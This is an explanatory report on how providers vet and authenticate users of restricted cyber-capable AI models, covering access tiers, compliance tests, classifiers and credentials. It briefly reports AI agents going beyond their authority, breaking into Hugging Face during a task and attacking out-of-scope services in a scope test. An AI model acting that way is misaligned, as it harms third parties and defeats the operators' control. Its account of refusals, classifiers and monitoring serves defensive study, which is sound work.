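# Telling Authorised Use of Restricted Cyber-Capable AI Models from Adversary Use

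## What restricted cyber models are and why authorised and hostile use look alike

A restricted cyber model is an AI model, or a setting of one, that helps with offensive security work and is open only to approved users. Offensive security work means searching software for weaknesses and showing what an attacker could do with them. Companies pay for this work so they can fix the weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Each provider, the company that runs the model, vets applicants through a trusted-access programme, and an organisation or individual that passes becomes an access holder. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program, and Google's is Fairwind.

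The public versions of these companies' models refuse much of the same work, because a criminal could ask for it in the same words. Those refusals also stop people who defend software. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. Approved users get fewer refusals, but somebody then has to tell proper use of their accounts from improper use, and the text of a request rarely shows which it is.

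### From a flaw to a working attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the programmers never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Restricted cyber models can find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, its newest restricted model at the time, to examine V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model found that V8's compiler skipped a safety check when converting values to integers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. Code that used this number as a position in a list could then read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. The model also found a second flaw, and an attacker who chained the two could escape the sandbox that V8 uses to contain such damage.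 OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the compiler flaw.

Everything up to the report to Google is what an attacker would have done too.

The newest models do this in bulk. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026), researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. The Linux exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it.

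### Dual-use requests

A dual-use request can serve defence or attack, depending on who makes it and which system it targets. Security work constantly involves dual-use requests to find a flaw, prove that someone could exploit it, or test a login.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send this before releasing an update, but so might an attacker who has pasted in someone else's code, since the word "my" doesn't prove ownership. With open-source software, knowing whose code it is hardly helps to tell the two apart, because anyone may read it.

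Defenders have good reasons to prove that a flaw is exploitable. A security team may have a long list of suspected flaws, and it can use working exploits to find out which ones an intruder could really use. After a repair, the team can run the same exploit again to check whether the repair worked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a pair of prompts that show how easily this work can become an attack. The first asked for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a toolkit for building websites. The second asked the model to try that exploit on a live internet address by running "uname", a harmless command that prints the name of the operating system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the restricted model at the time, wrote a program to probe the address for the flaw, attempt the break-in and save whatever came back. Neither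 prompt included any evidence of who owned the address.

Login testing has the same problem. Like an intruder, a tester checking a company's sign-in page tries to get past the password, skip the second check or take over a session that someone has already opened. OpenAI's sample prompts from August 2026 include a request for a tool that gets round the permission prompts of Keychain, the password store on Apple computers, and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, which can keep a person signed in to websites. An intruder would want such a tool to steal data from a staff laptop, and a company's own attack team might want it to learn what could be stolen.

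Authorised and hostile use also look alike on the network. If two people send the same exploit to the same server, the server receives the same bytes. A contract, an employer's instruction or ownership of the machine makes one of them a tester, but none of these appears in the traffic. OpenAI concludes that wider access depends on confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

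### The two layers that approval can relax

Providers limit dual-use help in two ways. They train the model to decline certain requests, and they run separate programs called classifiers that screen activity and can block it. A user who sent the React prompt to the ordinary GPT-5.5 could encounter either safeguard. Sometimes the user saw a notice that the system had flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, and at other times the model declined to write the exploit and offered a version scanner or rules for searching logs.

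The difference matters for approval because a provider can loosen a classifier for one account without changing the model or loosening the classifier for other accounts. Trained refusals are part of the model, and the direct way to reduce them is to train another version. Classifiers can also use more than text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading general-purpose model in the summer of 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can intervene while it is working. OpenAI said they blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than was blocked with earlier models, and acknowledged that they would also affect harmless users.

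At launch, OpenAI's two access tiers closely matched the two layers. Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, removed the outside screening on Sol but kept Sol's trained refusals. Daybreak Red, for attack-style testing, added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. The tiers now match the layers less closely. OpenAI's current help pages promise Blue users "reduced refusals" on some models, with most existing safeguards still in force, but not on GPT-6 Astra, the stronger general-purpose model of September 2026. Red users get reduced refusals on Astra as well.

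Every tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes the same Claude models, and the tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards on them. Anthropic warns approved users that the models may still refuse permitted work and that classifiers may still block it. It prohibits some uses at every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose, though this last rule misses attackers who hide their purpose.

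### What the completion-rate test measured

In August 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how much difference approval makes. Its internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, measured how often several models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing logins, gaining higher privileges on a machine and chaining several exploits together. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue.

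Sol's two scores differ by only half a point. Blue removed the outside screening, yet Sol still refused 98% of requests, so its trained refusals did nearly all the blocking on work this advanced. An attacker who got hold of a Blue account would have gained little for this kind of request, while one with a Red account would have gained a great deal.

The test measures compliance rather than skill, as OpenAI's other results from the same month show. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol with Blue access did better on a harder exploitation task involving V8 under the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also scored higher at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to the restricted model sometimes writing shorter reports. When OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber, it said the model was meant to be more permissive rather than much more capable.

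The compliance rate also doesn't measure safety, since a model that helped with every malicious request would score 100%. For the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI separately tested whether its models keep to the systems the user named. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test in which the model gets a difficult assignment in an environment full of supporting services that are easy to break into, and attacking any of those services counts as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had complied with 95% of requests, went out of bounds in 5.51% of graded runs, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's observed rate fell to zero. These results cover models that go out of bounds by themselves, and don't address users who deliberately name a target they aren't authorised to attack.

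### How the programmes developed

OpenAI had been warning of the problem since late 2025. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that the company's models scored 27% in August 2025 and 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI started its first programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme was meant to check the person making a request, because checking the request itself had caused so much friction for honest users.

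Anthropic took a narrower route in April with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access through *Project Glasswing* (2026) to eleven partner organisations, among them Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

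A week later OpenAI opened its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber to the most thoroughly vetted of them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justified this approach by arguing that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. A preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, and the full version in June.

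Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and GPT-5.6-Cyber launched on 10 August. In September Google gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Shao reports that the Fairwind version has no cyber guardrails. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single access level of its Cyber Verification Program with three. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in testing and exploit development, and Specialized Access extends that to critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access. The tiers now cover Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 as well as newer versions of Anthropic's other models.

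GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November, was OpenAI's fourth cyber model of the year and the first it rated Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its own risk framework. Riley notes, however, that Irregular, an outside AI security laboratory, found the model broadly comparable to GPT-6 Astra, but better on long tasks with many steps. Only selected Red customers had access at launch, and OpenAI still requires separate approval to use it.

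### Four cases and three observers

The prompt about running "uname" on a live address can come from four quite different situations.

Suppose a bank's security team has Red access. One of its testers, who is approved to use the model, sends the prompt with the address of the bank's own web server for an approved test that her manager has asked her to run.

Now suppose she enters the address of a supplier whose systems she has no permission to test. She may be curious, malicious or careless with a list of addresses, but in each case she is an approved user exceeding her authority. OpenAI's abuse policy forbids dual-use work "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Software agents can also exceed their authority. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task.

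An outsider who has stolen the tester's password or access key can also send the prompt. The account is approved, but the vetting the bank went through did not cover the person now using it.

Finally, the sender may be an adversary with a comparable model of their own, either from another provider or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run privately. In February, OpenAI expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and Anthropic made a similar forecast in April. By August, The Hacker News (2026) was reporting that attackers had greatly increased their use of AI to work faster and at larger scale, but had not discovered new or more sophisticated techniques.

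Three parties might notice any of this, and each sees a different part of it. The provider can see the account, the prompts and the answers, but it sees less if the customer reaches the model through another company's platform or has zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. The access holder knows its staff and what it has asked them to test. The defender of the target sees what arrives at its own systems but not the prompts. In internal use, where a team tests its own organisation, the access holder and the defender are the same organisation, though often different departments.

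| Case | Provider | Access holder | Defender of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved user, approved task | A known account sending attack-like prompts; no direct view of the permission behind them | A named tester and a test that it ordered | An apparent attack, which fits a planned test if someone gave notice |
| Approved user exceeding their authority | The same account and similar prompts, perhaps naming an unusual target | A named tester and a target outside the agreed list, if anyone compares the two | An apparent attack that fits no agreed test |
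| Outsider using an approved account | A known account, perhaps on a new device or at an odd hour | Work that none of its testers recognises, if anyone asks them | An apparent attack, with no sign of whose account produced it |
| Adversary with a comparable model of their own | Nothing | Nothing | An apparent attack, with no approved account behind it |

The entries in the defender's column are nearly the same in every row, and the differences depend mostly on whether somebody gave notice beforehand. The provider can spot a stolen account more easily than a tester working outside her list, because a thief may use a new device while the tester uses her usual one. The access holder can catch the tester, but only by comparing what she did with what it had agreed to.

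Neither of them can reach an adversary who uses a separate model. If a bank under attack asks OpenAI whether a Daybreak account was responsible and OpenAI finds no matching session, the bank has ruled out one source. The attacker may be using another provider's model, or one running on a private machine with no provider to ask.

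## Checking who applies for access

A provider can choose who gets access to its own model, though it can't stop an attacker who uses somebody else's. OpenAI and Anthropic screen applicants in much the same order. They find out who the applicants are, ask what security work they do, collect promises about how they will use and protect the model, and then decide.

In 2025, before either programme began, proponents of "differential access" suggested that AI developers give defenders more cyber capability than the general public. The developer would first check an applicant's legal status, its security practices and the backgrounds of the staff who would use the model. The proponents added that an outside body might do the vetting better where the developer lacked the expertise or competed with the applicant. An outside company now checks identities for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the two companies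 mostly judge suitability themselves. OpenAI also sells security tools, so some of the firms it vets may be its competitors.

### From application to decision

Someone with authority over an organisation's account has to submit its application. At OpenAI, any employee can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Anthropic takes one application per organisation, from an owner or administrator of the account that will use the model. A tester at a bank therefore can't get restricted access in the bank's name without an administrator knowing. People who work alone apply for themselves, and at both companies they can apply only for the lowest tier.

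The identity check comes next, and both companies use the contractor Persona for it. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical photo ID and a phone, because Persona may ask for a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and business registration number. OpenAI calls its check for organisations Know Your Business, after the customer checks that banks carry out. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that Persona emails the contact named on the application form. After that person completes the check, OpenAI itself assesses eligibility and suitability.

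Some people dislike handing over a passport to use a chatbot. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported users' worries about what would happen to their data. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic staff can view the records when needed, for example to review an appeal, but don't copy them.

After checking identity, providers ask about the applicant's work. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's security capabilities and planned defensive tasks. It weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion presumably helps applicants who maintain widely used software. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval. Applicants to Anthropic describe their work, supply the evidence their tier requires, declare that they have certain security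 controls and accept the terms. If an applicant for a higher tier already qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower one while it finishes the review.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI also withdraws individual approvals for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as a lapsed paid plan or the loss of a required security key from the account. A withdrawn approval is therefore poor evidence that somebody misused the model.

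### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Blue is open to organisations and to individuals aged 18 or over. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key before the identity check can begin, and passing the check doesn't guarantee approval. Organisations apply from inside OpenAI's products.

Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may have it as an exception. An organisation's account owner has to ask an OpenAI account representative about Red. OpenAI assesses requests for Red separately, so a company with Blue can't assume it will qualify. OpenAI describes the verification for Red as stronger. It publishes the topics it asks about and the factors it weighs but, unlike Anthropic, it doesn't publish a list of qualifying documents. OpenAI also verifies an approved organisation's security setup before anyone there can use GPT-6 Cyber.

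### The evidence Anthropic asks for

Anthropic asks for more at each tier. The table covers internal use; work for customers needs a separate approval.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Identity | Photo ID and perhaps a selfie; organisations add their legal name, address and registration number | As for an organisation seeking Defense Access | As for an organisation seeking Defense Access |
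| Evidence of security work | A description of the work | Depends on the applicant: for example testers' certifications, a redacted test report, a registry listing or a professional accreditation | Evidence of authority to test critical systems, and details of the work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Controls the applicant declares | Multi-factor login and frequent replacement of access keys | Stronger login, key replacement, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
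| Review | Target of two days | Target of two weeks, currently slower because of demand | No target; Anthropic reviews every applicant in depth with the US government |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on who is applying. A company with its own testers has to prove that it runs a security programme. It can submit the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, a current certificate under the ISO/IEC 27001 security standard, an auditor's SOC 2 Type II report, or details of a bug bounty programme that has paid outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. It also names the team and its leader, gives the team's approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must show that the testers are competent, through certifications such as OSCP, public research or a redacted report of an earlier test. Operators of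 critical infrastructure also submit their listing in a sector registry. A government team supplies the same details about its testers and the same confirmation, but doesn't have to prove that it has a security programme.

An established testing firm needs only one of the following in its own name: accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a vulnerability. Smaller firms that have none of these must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about their testing services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

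Some of this evidence is more about skill than honesty. A CVE credit shows that a firm can find flaws and that somebody reported at least one of them, but it doesn't show that the firm asks permission before testing a live system. A client's contract is better evidence of permission, but only for a past job. The one-year minimum delays an attacker who sets up a front company, but the attacker could wait or buy an older company. None of the documents shows which systems the applicant will test next.

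### What the providers check and what they take on trust

Anthropic encourages applicants to link to sources that its reviewers can check independently, such as a public registry, a certification directory or the issuer's own page. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. If a firm says CREST has accredited it, for example, a reviewer can look the firm up with CREST.

Other documents are harder to classify. An auditor issues a SOC 2 report, but the auditor examined the organisation earlier and for a different purpose. A reviewer can judge the quality of the work from a redacted test report, but the applicant chose what to redact.

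Much of what remains is a signed declaration, which providers also call an attestation, in which an organisation formally promises that it has certain controls or authority. Applicants to Anthropic make such promises about background checks, company-controlled devices and the advance approval of tests. Software can confirm a few of the declared controls. Anthropic's console, for instance, keeps a workspace inactive until its access-key settings meet the rules, but console settings cannot confirm that a manager approved a particular test.

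OpenAI lists legal attestations among its controls, alongside identity verification, account security, monitoring and limits on approved use. An attestation won't stop an applicant who is prepared to lie, but it has some value even if nobody checks it. Someone at the applicant's organisation has to find out whether the declared control exists, and a false attestation gives the provider a clear reason to end access.

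### Accountability and purpose

A verified identity gives the provider someone to hold responsible. If an approved account sends an exploit to a stranger's server, the provider knows which company to call and can give investigators a legal name and address. People who have shown a passport also have more to lose than people with throwaway accounts, so the check should deter some attackers from applying. A provider can therefore reasonably start out trusting a vetted account more than an anonymous one.

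But identity is weak evidence of what someone is doing in a particular session. Suppose the bank's tester examines the bank's own server on Monday, with permission, and a supplier's server on Tuesday, without it. Her identity record is the same on both days. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why the record can't separate them:

odds of misuse after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if this is misuse ÷ chance of seeing it if this is authorised work)

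The account has a verified owner on both days, so the fraction is 100% over 100%, or one, and the odds don't change. The record would also be the same if a thief logged in with her password. Vetting lowers the provider's starting odds. After that, only evidence that differs between the two days, such as the target's address or the agreed scope of the test, can change them.

### Wide access or a small circle

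In April 2026 the two companies disagreed about how many people to let in. OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, so that its staff wouldn't choose arbitrarily among legitimate users. It could automate these checks over time. It said it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

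The practical case for wide access is that attackers also target schools, hospitals and water utilities, which are unlikely to be invited into a small programme. Supporters of differential access warned of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers get strong AI tools while most defenders are still waiting for theirs. Limiting a model to a small group does not stop attackers who have other models.

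With Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead limited access to a small group of organisations. One argument for this approach is that each approved organisation adds passwords that could be stolen and employees who might exceed their authority. A provider can also examine fifty applicants far more closely than fifty thousand. People without access can still benefit, because when Apple finds and fixes a flaw, the update removes it from the device of everyone who installs it.

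Under the 2025 proposals, fewer people would get access to more capable models. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities openly, manage access to stronger ones, and deny the most dangerous to everyone except a few selected defenders. They would also favour applicants whose work protects many others and who can keep the model secure.

For the benefits to spread beyond the small group with access, somebody must have time to fix what the group finds. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) examines a two-week search of the Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22, or about one in five, were genuine vulnerabilities. If an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000. These figures are illustrative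 and are not Mozilla's actual costs.

A company can budget for that, but many open-source maintainers do the work unpaid, on nights and weekends. Pesoli and colleagues fear that maintainers will receive more and more reports from outsiders' AI tools without being able to afford comparable tools of their own. Wider access would help maintainers get such tools, but it could also increase the number of reports, because more people would be sending them. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers. The credits pay for running the model, but somebody still has to review the results. Pesoli and colleagues also argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few providers for access, and should use open-weight models as well.

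The two companies' policies have since become more similar. Anthropic now accepts individuals with a paid plan for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models, while OpenAI keeps its most permissive models for organisations. Light checks for defensive work and heavy ones for writing exploits seem a reasonable compromise, provided the lower tier isn't much use to an attacker. In OpenAI's August test, Blue access barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol complied with advanced requests, which gives some support for this approach, but the result could be different for each new model.

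### Refusals and the reverification fault

An honest security firm can still be refused access because of its country's laws or its client list. In October 2026 Anthropic said it may turn down organisations whose main business isn't defence, or whose identity and work it can't confirm. It also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Anthropic says those it refuses can keep using its general models and can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

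On OpenAI's community forum, independent users complain mostly about decisions that nobody will explain. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held access since April had a work account that couldn't meet the new account-security rules, so OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal one. The user passed Persona's identity check on the new account, but OpenAI's site still reported that it couldn't verify the user or that the account was ineligible. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user describes losing access in July over a lapsed paid plan and then getting stuck on a page that offered only to retry verification. OpenAI's email had told the user to contact Support about errors, but Support replied that it couldn't override the result. OpenAI's stated policy is that Support can't override decisions or give details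 of the checks behind them.

The largest failure came on 19 August 2026, nine days after Blue launched. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, many users reported that Blue had vanished and the site was asking them to restart verification, in several cases without warning. A reply posted on OpenAI's behalf attributed the problem to a technical issue affecting "a limited set of users" and told them to look for an email with instructions for verifying again.

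That didn't work for some of them either. One user reported three rejections, after which the site wouldn't let them try again. Another had held access for more than a month. Support confirmed that the technical issue was to blame and advised reapplying, but the new application came back ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. These accounts come from people who went to a forum because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how common the problem was.

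OpenAI later said on its help page that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised, writing "This was our error", but hasn't said what the issue was. The fault may have erased valid approvals. It may also have let through people who should have failed, which would explain why correcting it meant removing their access and why OpenAI then found some of them ineligible. If so, some Blue accounts had reduced refusals for days or weeks because of a faulty check. OpenAI judges the new applications under its current rules, and a previous approval doesn't guarantee another.

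## Tying each session to a verified person, device or program

A provider checks an applicant's identity once, but the approved account may then open hundreds of sessions. Each time, the provider needs evidence that whoever is connecting is the person or program it approved. A password is weak evidence because anyone who learns it can use it from anywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for credentials that are harder to copy, or that a thief could use only briefly before they expire.

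Better credentials mainly help against an outsider using an approved account. They don't stop a bank's security tester from signing in as herself and then attacking a supplier.

### How a security key works

A security key is a small device that its owner uses to sign in, usually by plugging it into a USB port or tapping it against a phone. Current models follow an open standard called FIDO2. The technology is not specific to AI. *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story*, published by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes how about 40,000 users at the Department of Agriculture sign in to the department's network with FIDO.

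Suppose an independent researcher registers a security key with OpenAI. OpenAI's site sends her browser a random number, called a challenge, and the browser passes it to the device along with the site's domain name. When she touches the device, it creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys for that domain alone. OpenAI stores the public key with her account, and the private key stays inside the device.

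During registration the device can also supply a hardware attestation, a signed statement that proves what model of device it is. The manufacturer installs the signing key at the factory, and OpenAI can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Manufacturers normally put the same key into a large batch of devices, so the attestation identifies the model but not the owner. The manufacturer's signature backs this attestation, whereas the attestations in an application form are only promises by the applicant.

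When the researcher signs in later, OpenAI sends a new challenge. Her browser adds the address of the website she is on. When she touches the device, it signs the challenge and address with the private key for that domain. OpenAI checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the website address is its own.

This defeats phishing, in which an attacker lures someone to a copy of the real login page. If the researcher typed a password and a one-time code into the copy, the attacker could enter both on the real site within seconds. Yubico's *Securing federal government agencies with phishing-resistant MFA* lists text messages, app notifications and one-time codes as vulnerable to this attack. Yubico sells security keys, which resist it because the browser gives the device the fake site's domain, and the device has no private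 key for that domain. The login therefore fails even if the researcher is fooled. Recording an old signature doesn't help the attacker either, because the next login will have a different challenge.

### What a security key doesn't prevent

The user needs the device only to log in. Afterwards the website gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with each request so that the user doesn't have to sign in again. A thief who copies the cookie can often continue the session on another computer. One of OpenAI's sample prompts from August asked for a tool that decrypts such cookies, so a restricted cyber model could help someone steal access to another approved account.

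SecurityBrief lists session hijacking among the attacks that have led specialists to recommend stronger logins, but a security key gives little protection once a session is open. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a setting that shortens sessions, so a copied cookie stops working sooner. Users can also review their open sessions and get an alert at each login. The alert may not help with a copied cookie, because a thief who uses one doesn't need to log in.

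An infected computer is harder to deal with. Malicious software can't copy the private key out of the device, but it can wait for the researcher to sign in and then send its own requests through her session. The requests come from her usual computer and network address, so the provider is less likely to notice them than if a thief had moved the session elsewhere.

The researcher could also lend her access by handing over the device and its PIN, or by signing in and letting a friend take the keyboard. A login with a security key proves that somebody had the device, but it doesn't repeat the passport and selfie checks from the application. Even a fingerprint reader wouldn't stop an owner who signs in willingly and then lets someone else take over. OpenAI's rules forbid sharing access, so the company has grounds to close the account if it finds out.

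### OpenAI's rules for individuals

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with security keys or passkeys. A passkey uses the same kind of key pair as a security key, but a phone, computer or password manager can also hold it. From 1 June, individuals in Trusted Access for Cyber had to turn on this setting to use the most capable and permissive models, though passkeys held in software still qualified.

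In August, OpenAI said it would require hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts from 1 September. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that members without a key would revert to ordinary model access from that date. According to OpenAI's help pages, existing individual users had until 1 October, so OpenAI seems to have given them another month.

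OpenAI accepts only security keys that have current FIDO2 certification and a private key that nobody can export. It uses hardware attestation to verify a key's model at registration, so users must agree if their browser asks for permission to share this information. OpenAI also rejects the TrustKey T110 and T120. Passkeys saved on a phone or computer don't meet the requirement. Many password managers copy passkeys between a user's devices through the cloud, so someone who broke into the cloud account might obtain them.

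Users must register at least two ways to sign in, and only one has to be a hardware key. OpenAI's set-up checklist includes a separate step for choosing which hardware keys to use with Daybreak, but doesn't make clear whether Daybreak requires one in every session. If Daybreak doesn't, an attacker with only the researcher's other passkey might get into her approved account.

The researcher's security key would give little protection if an attacker could reset her login through her email, so Advanced Account Security turns off account recovery by email and text message. A user who has lost every sign-in method needs a recovery key, a code saved when setting up the account, and then has to wait 48 hours. The delay gives the real owner some time to react if a thief has found the code. OpenAI's support staff can't bypass any of this, and a user who also loses the recovery keys may lose the account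 permanently.

Users who lose Daybreak approval because the setting is off or the hardware key is missing must fix the problem and then verify their identity again.

Advanced Account Security isn't available for accounts that a company manages through ChatGPT Enterprise or for accounts on an email domain that a company has claimed. Members of a smaller Business workspace who have individual Blue access still need the hardware key.

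### Single sign-on and address allowlists

Companies usually manage logins centrally. With single sign-on, the bank's tester signs in to the bank's own login system, which sends OpenAI a signed message confirming who she is. The bank decides what proof of identity to require, and it can close one account instead of dozens when she leaves.

OpenAI requires organisations to turn on and enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red. If single sign-on is on but not enforced, a tester or a thief might still get in with an ordinary OpenAI login.

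Single sign-on doesn't resist phishing by itself. If the bank's login page accepts a password and a text-message code, an attacker can phish both and use them to sign in to OpenAI through the bank. In April, OpenAI let organisations with trusted access sign a declaration that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant login, instead of having each member turn on Advanced Account Security. OpenAI can't confirm the declaration just from the messages the bank's login system sends. Anyone who took control of that system could also sign in as any of the bank's testers.

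Programs reach a model through its application programming interface (API) and usually identify themselves with an API key, a long string of characters that works much like a password. OpenAI ties each key to one organisation and one project, so a key from the bank's customer chatbot wouldn't work in the project that has Daybreak access.

For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also requires an address allowlist, a list of the network addresses it will accept API requests from. If a thief copies the bank's key and tries it from a rented server, OpenAI refuses the request. The allowlist may not stop an intruder already inside the bank's network, because many companies send all their outgoing traffic through a few shared addresses. A compromised laptop in the marketing department might use the same address as the security team's server.

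### Replacing API keys with short-lived tokens

Programmers often leave API keys in code, configuration files and logs, where other people can find them. A program can use a workload identity, which is short-lived and verifiable, instead of a stored key. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains how an organisation can set this up with an identity provider it already uses, such as Google Cloud or GitHub.

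Suppose the bank runs a program on Google Cloud every night to check whether the day's repairs have closed the flaws its testers found. An administrator first creates an Anthropic service account, a named identity for the program with no password or email address. The administrator then registers Google as an issuer, a company whose signed identity statements Anthropic should accept for the bank. Finally, the administrator adds a rule specifying which programs on Google Cloud may act as that service account.

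Each night the exchange goes as follows:

1. Google gives the program a signed identity token that names Google as the issuer and identifies the program.
2. The program sends this token to Anthropic and specifies which rule applies.
3. Anthropic checks the signature with Google's public key and compares the details in the token with the rule.
4. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token for the service account.
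5. The program includes the access token in its requests to Claude, and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

An access token lasts an hour by default, though Anthropic suggests ten minutes in its set-up wizard. Administrators can choose anything from a minute to a day. Anthropic also limits the lifetime to twice the time remaining on the identity token, with a minimum of one minute. If an identity token from Google has five minutes left, the access token will last ten minutes at most, even under a rule that allows an hour. By default, identity tokens that carry a unique number work only once, so a thief can't reuse one that the program has already exchanged.

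The arrangement is only as secure as the identity provider. Anthropic's *Authentication* warns that a long-lived secret earlier in the chain can undermine the arrangement. If the bank keeps a file containing a permanent Google password that can produce identity tokens, a thief who finds the file can get new access tokens indefinitely.

Set-up mistakes can also cause trouble. A rule can accept every program whose name starts with certain characters, so a loosely written one might let any program in the bank's production system act as the testing program. A forgotten API key can also go unnoticed, because Anthropic's client software uses any API key it finds in the program's settings instead of the federation settings. A team could set up federation correctly, see the program working, and not realise it is still using the old key. Anthropic recommends removing the key from every place that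 supplies it, checking which credential the program is using, and then deleting the key.

### How long a stolen credential remains useful

Shorter lifetimes reduce the harm from a theft, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose a credential lasts for a time T and a thief copies it at a random moment t after its creation. It stays valid for T − t, and since t is on average half of T:

average time left = T ÷ 2

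A stolen key that the bank replaces every seven days stays valid for another 3.5 days on average. A stolen one-hour token stays valid for another 30 minutes on average, and a ten-minute token for five minutes. Anthropic's client software normally replaces a token two minutes before it expires, which adds about a minute to both token averages.

Thieves don't always use stolen credentials immediately. They may sell a batch of keys or take time to work out what each key gives access to. If a credential has a lifetime of T, the chance that it is still valid after a delay of d is 1 − d ÷ T, or zero once d is longer than T. A day after the theft, a seven-day key therefore has a 6 in 7 chance, or about 86%, of still working, while a one-hour token will have expired.

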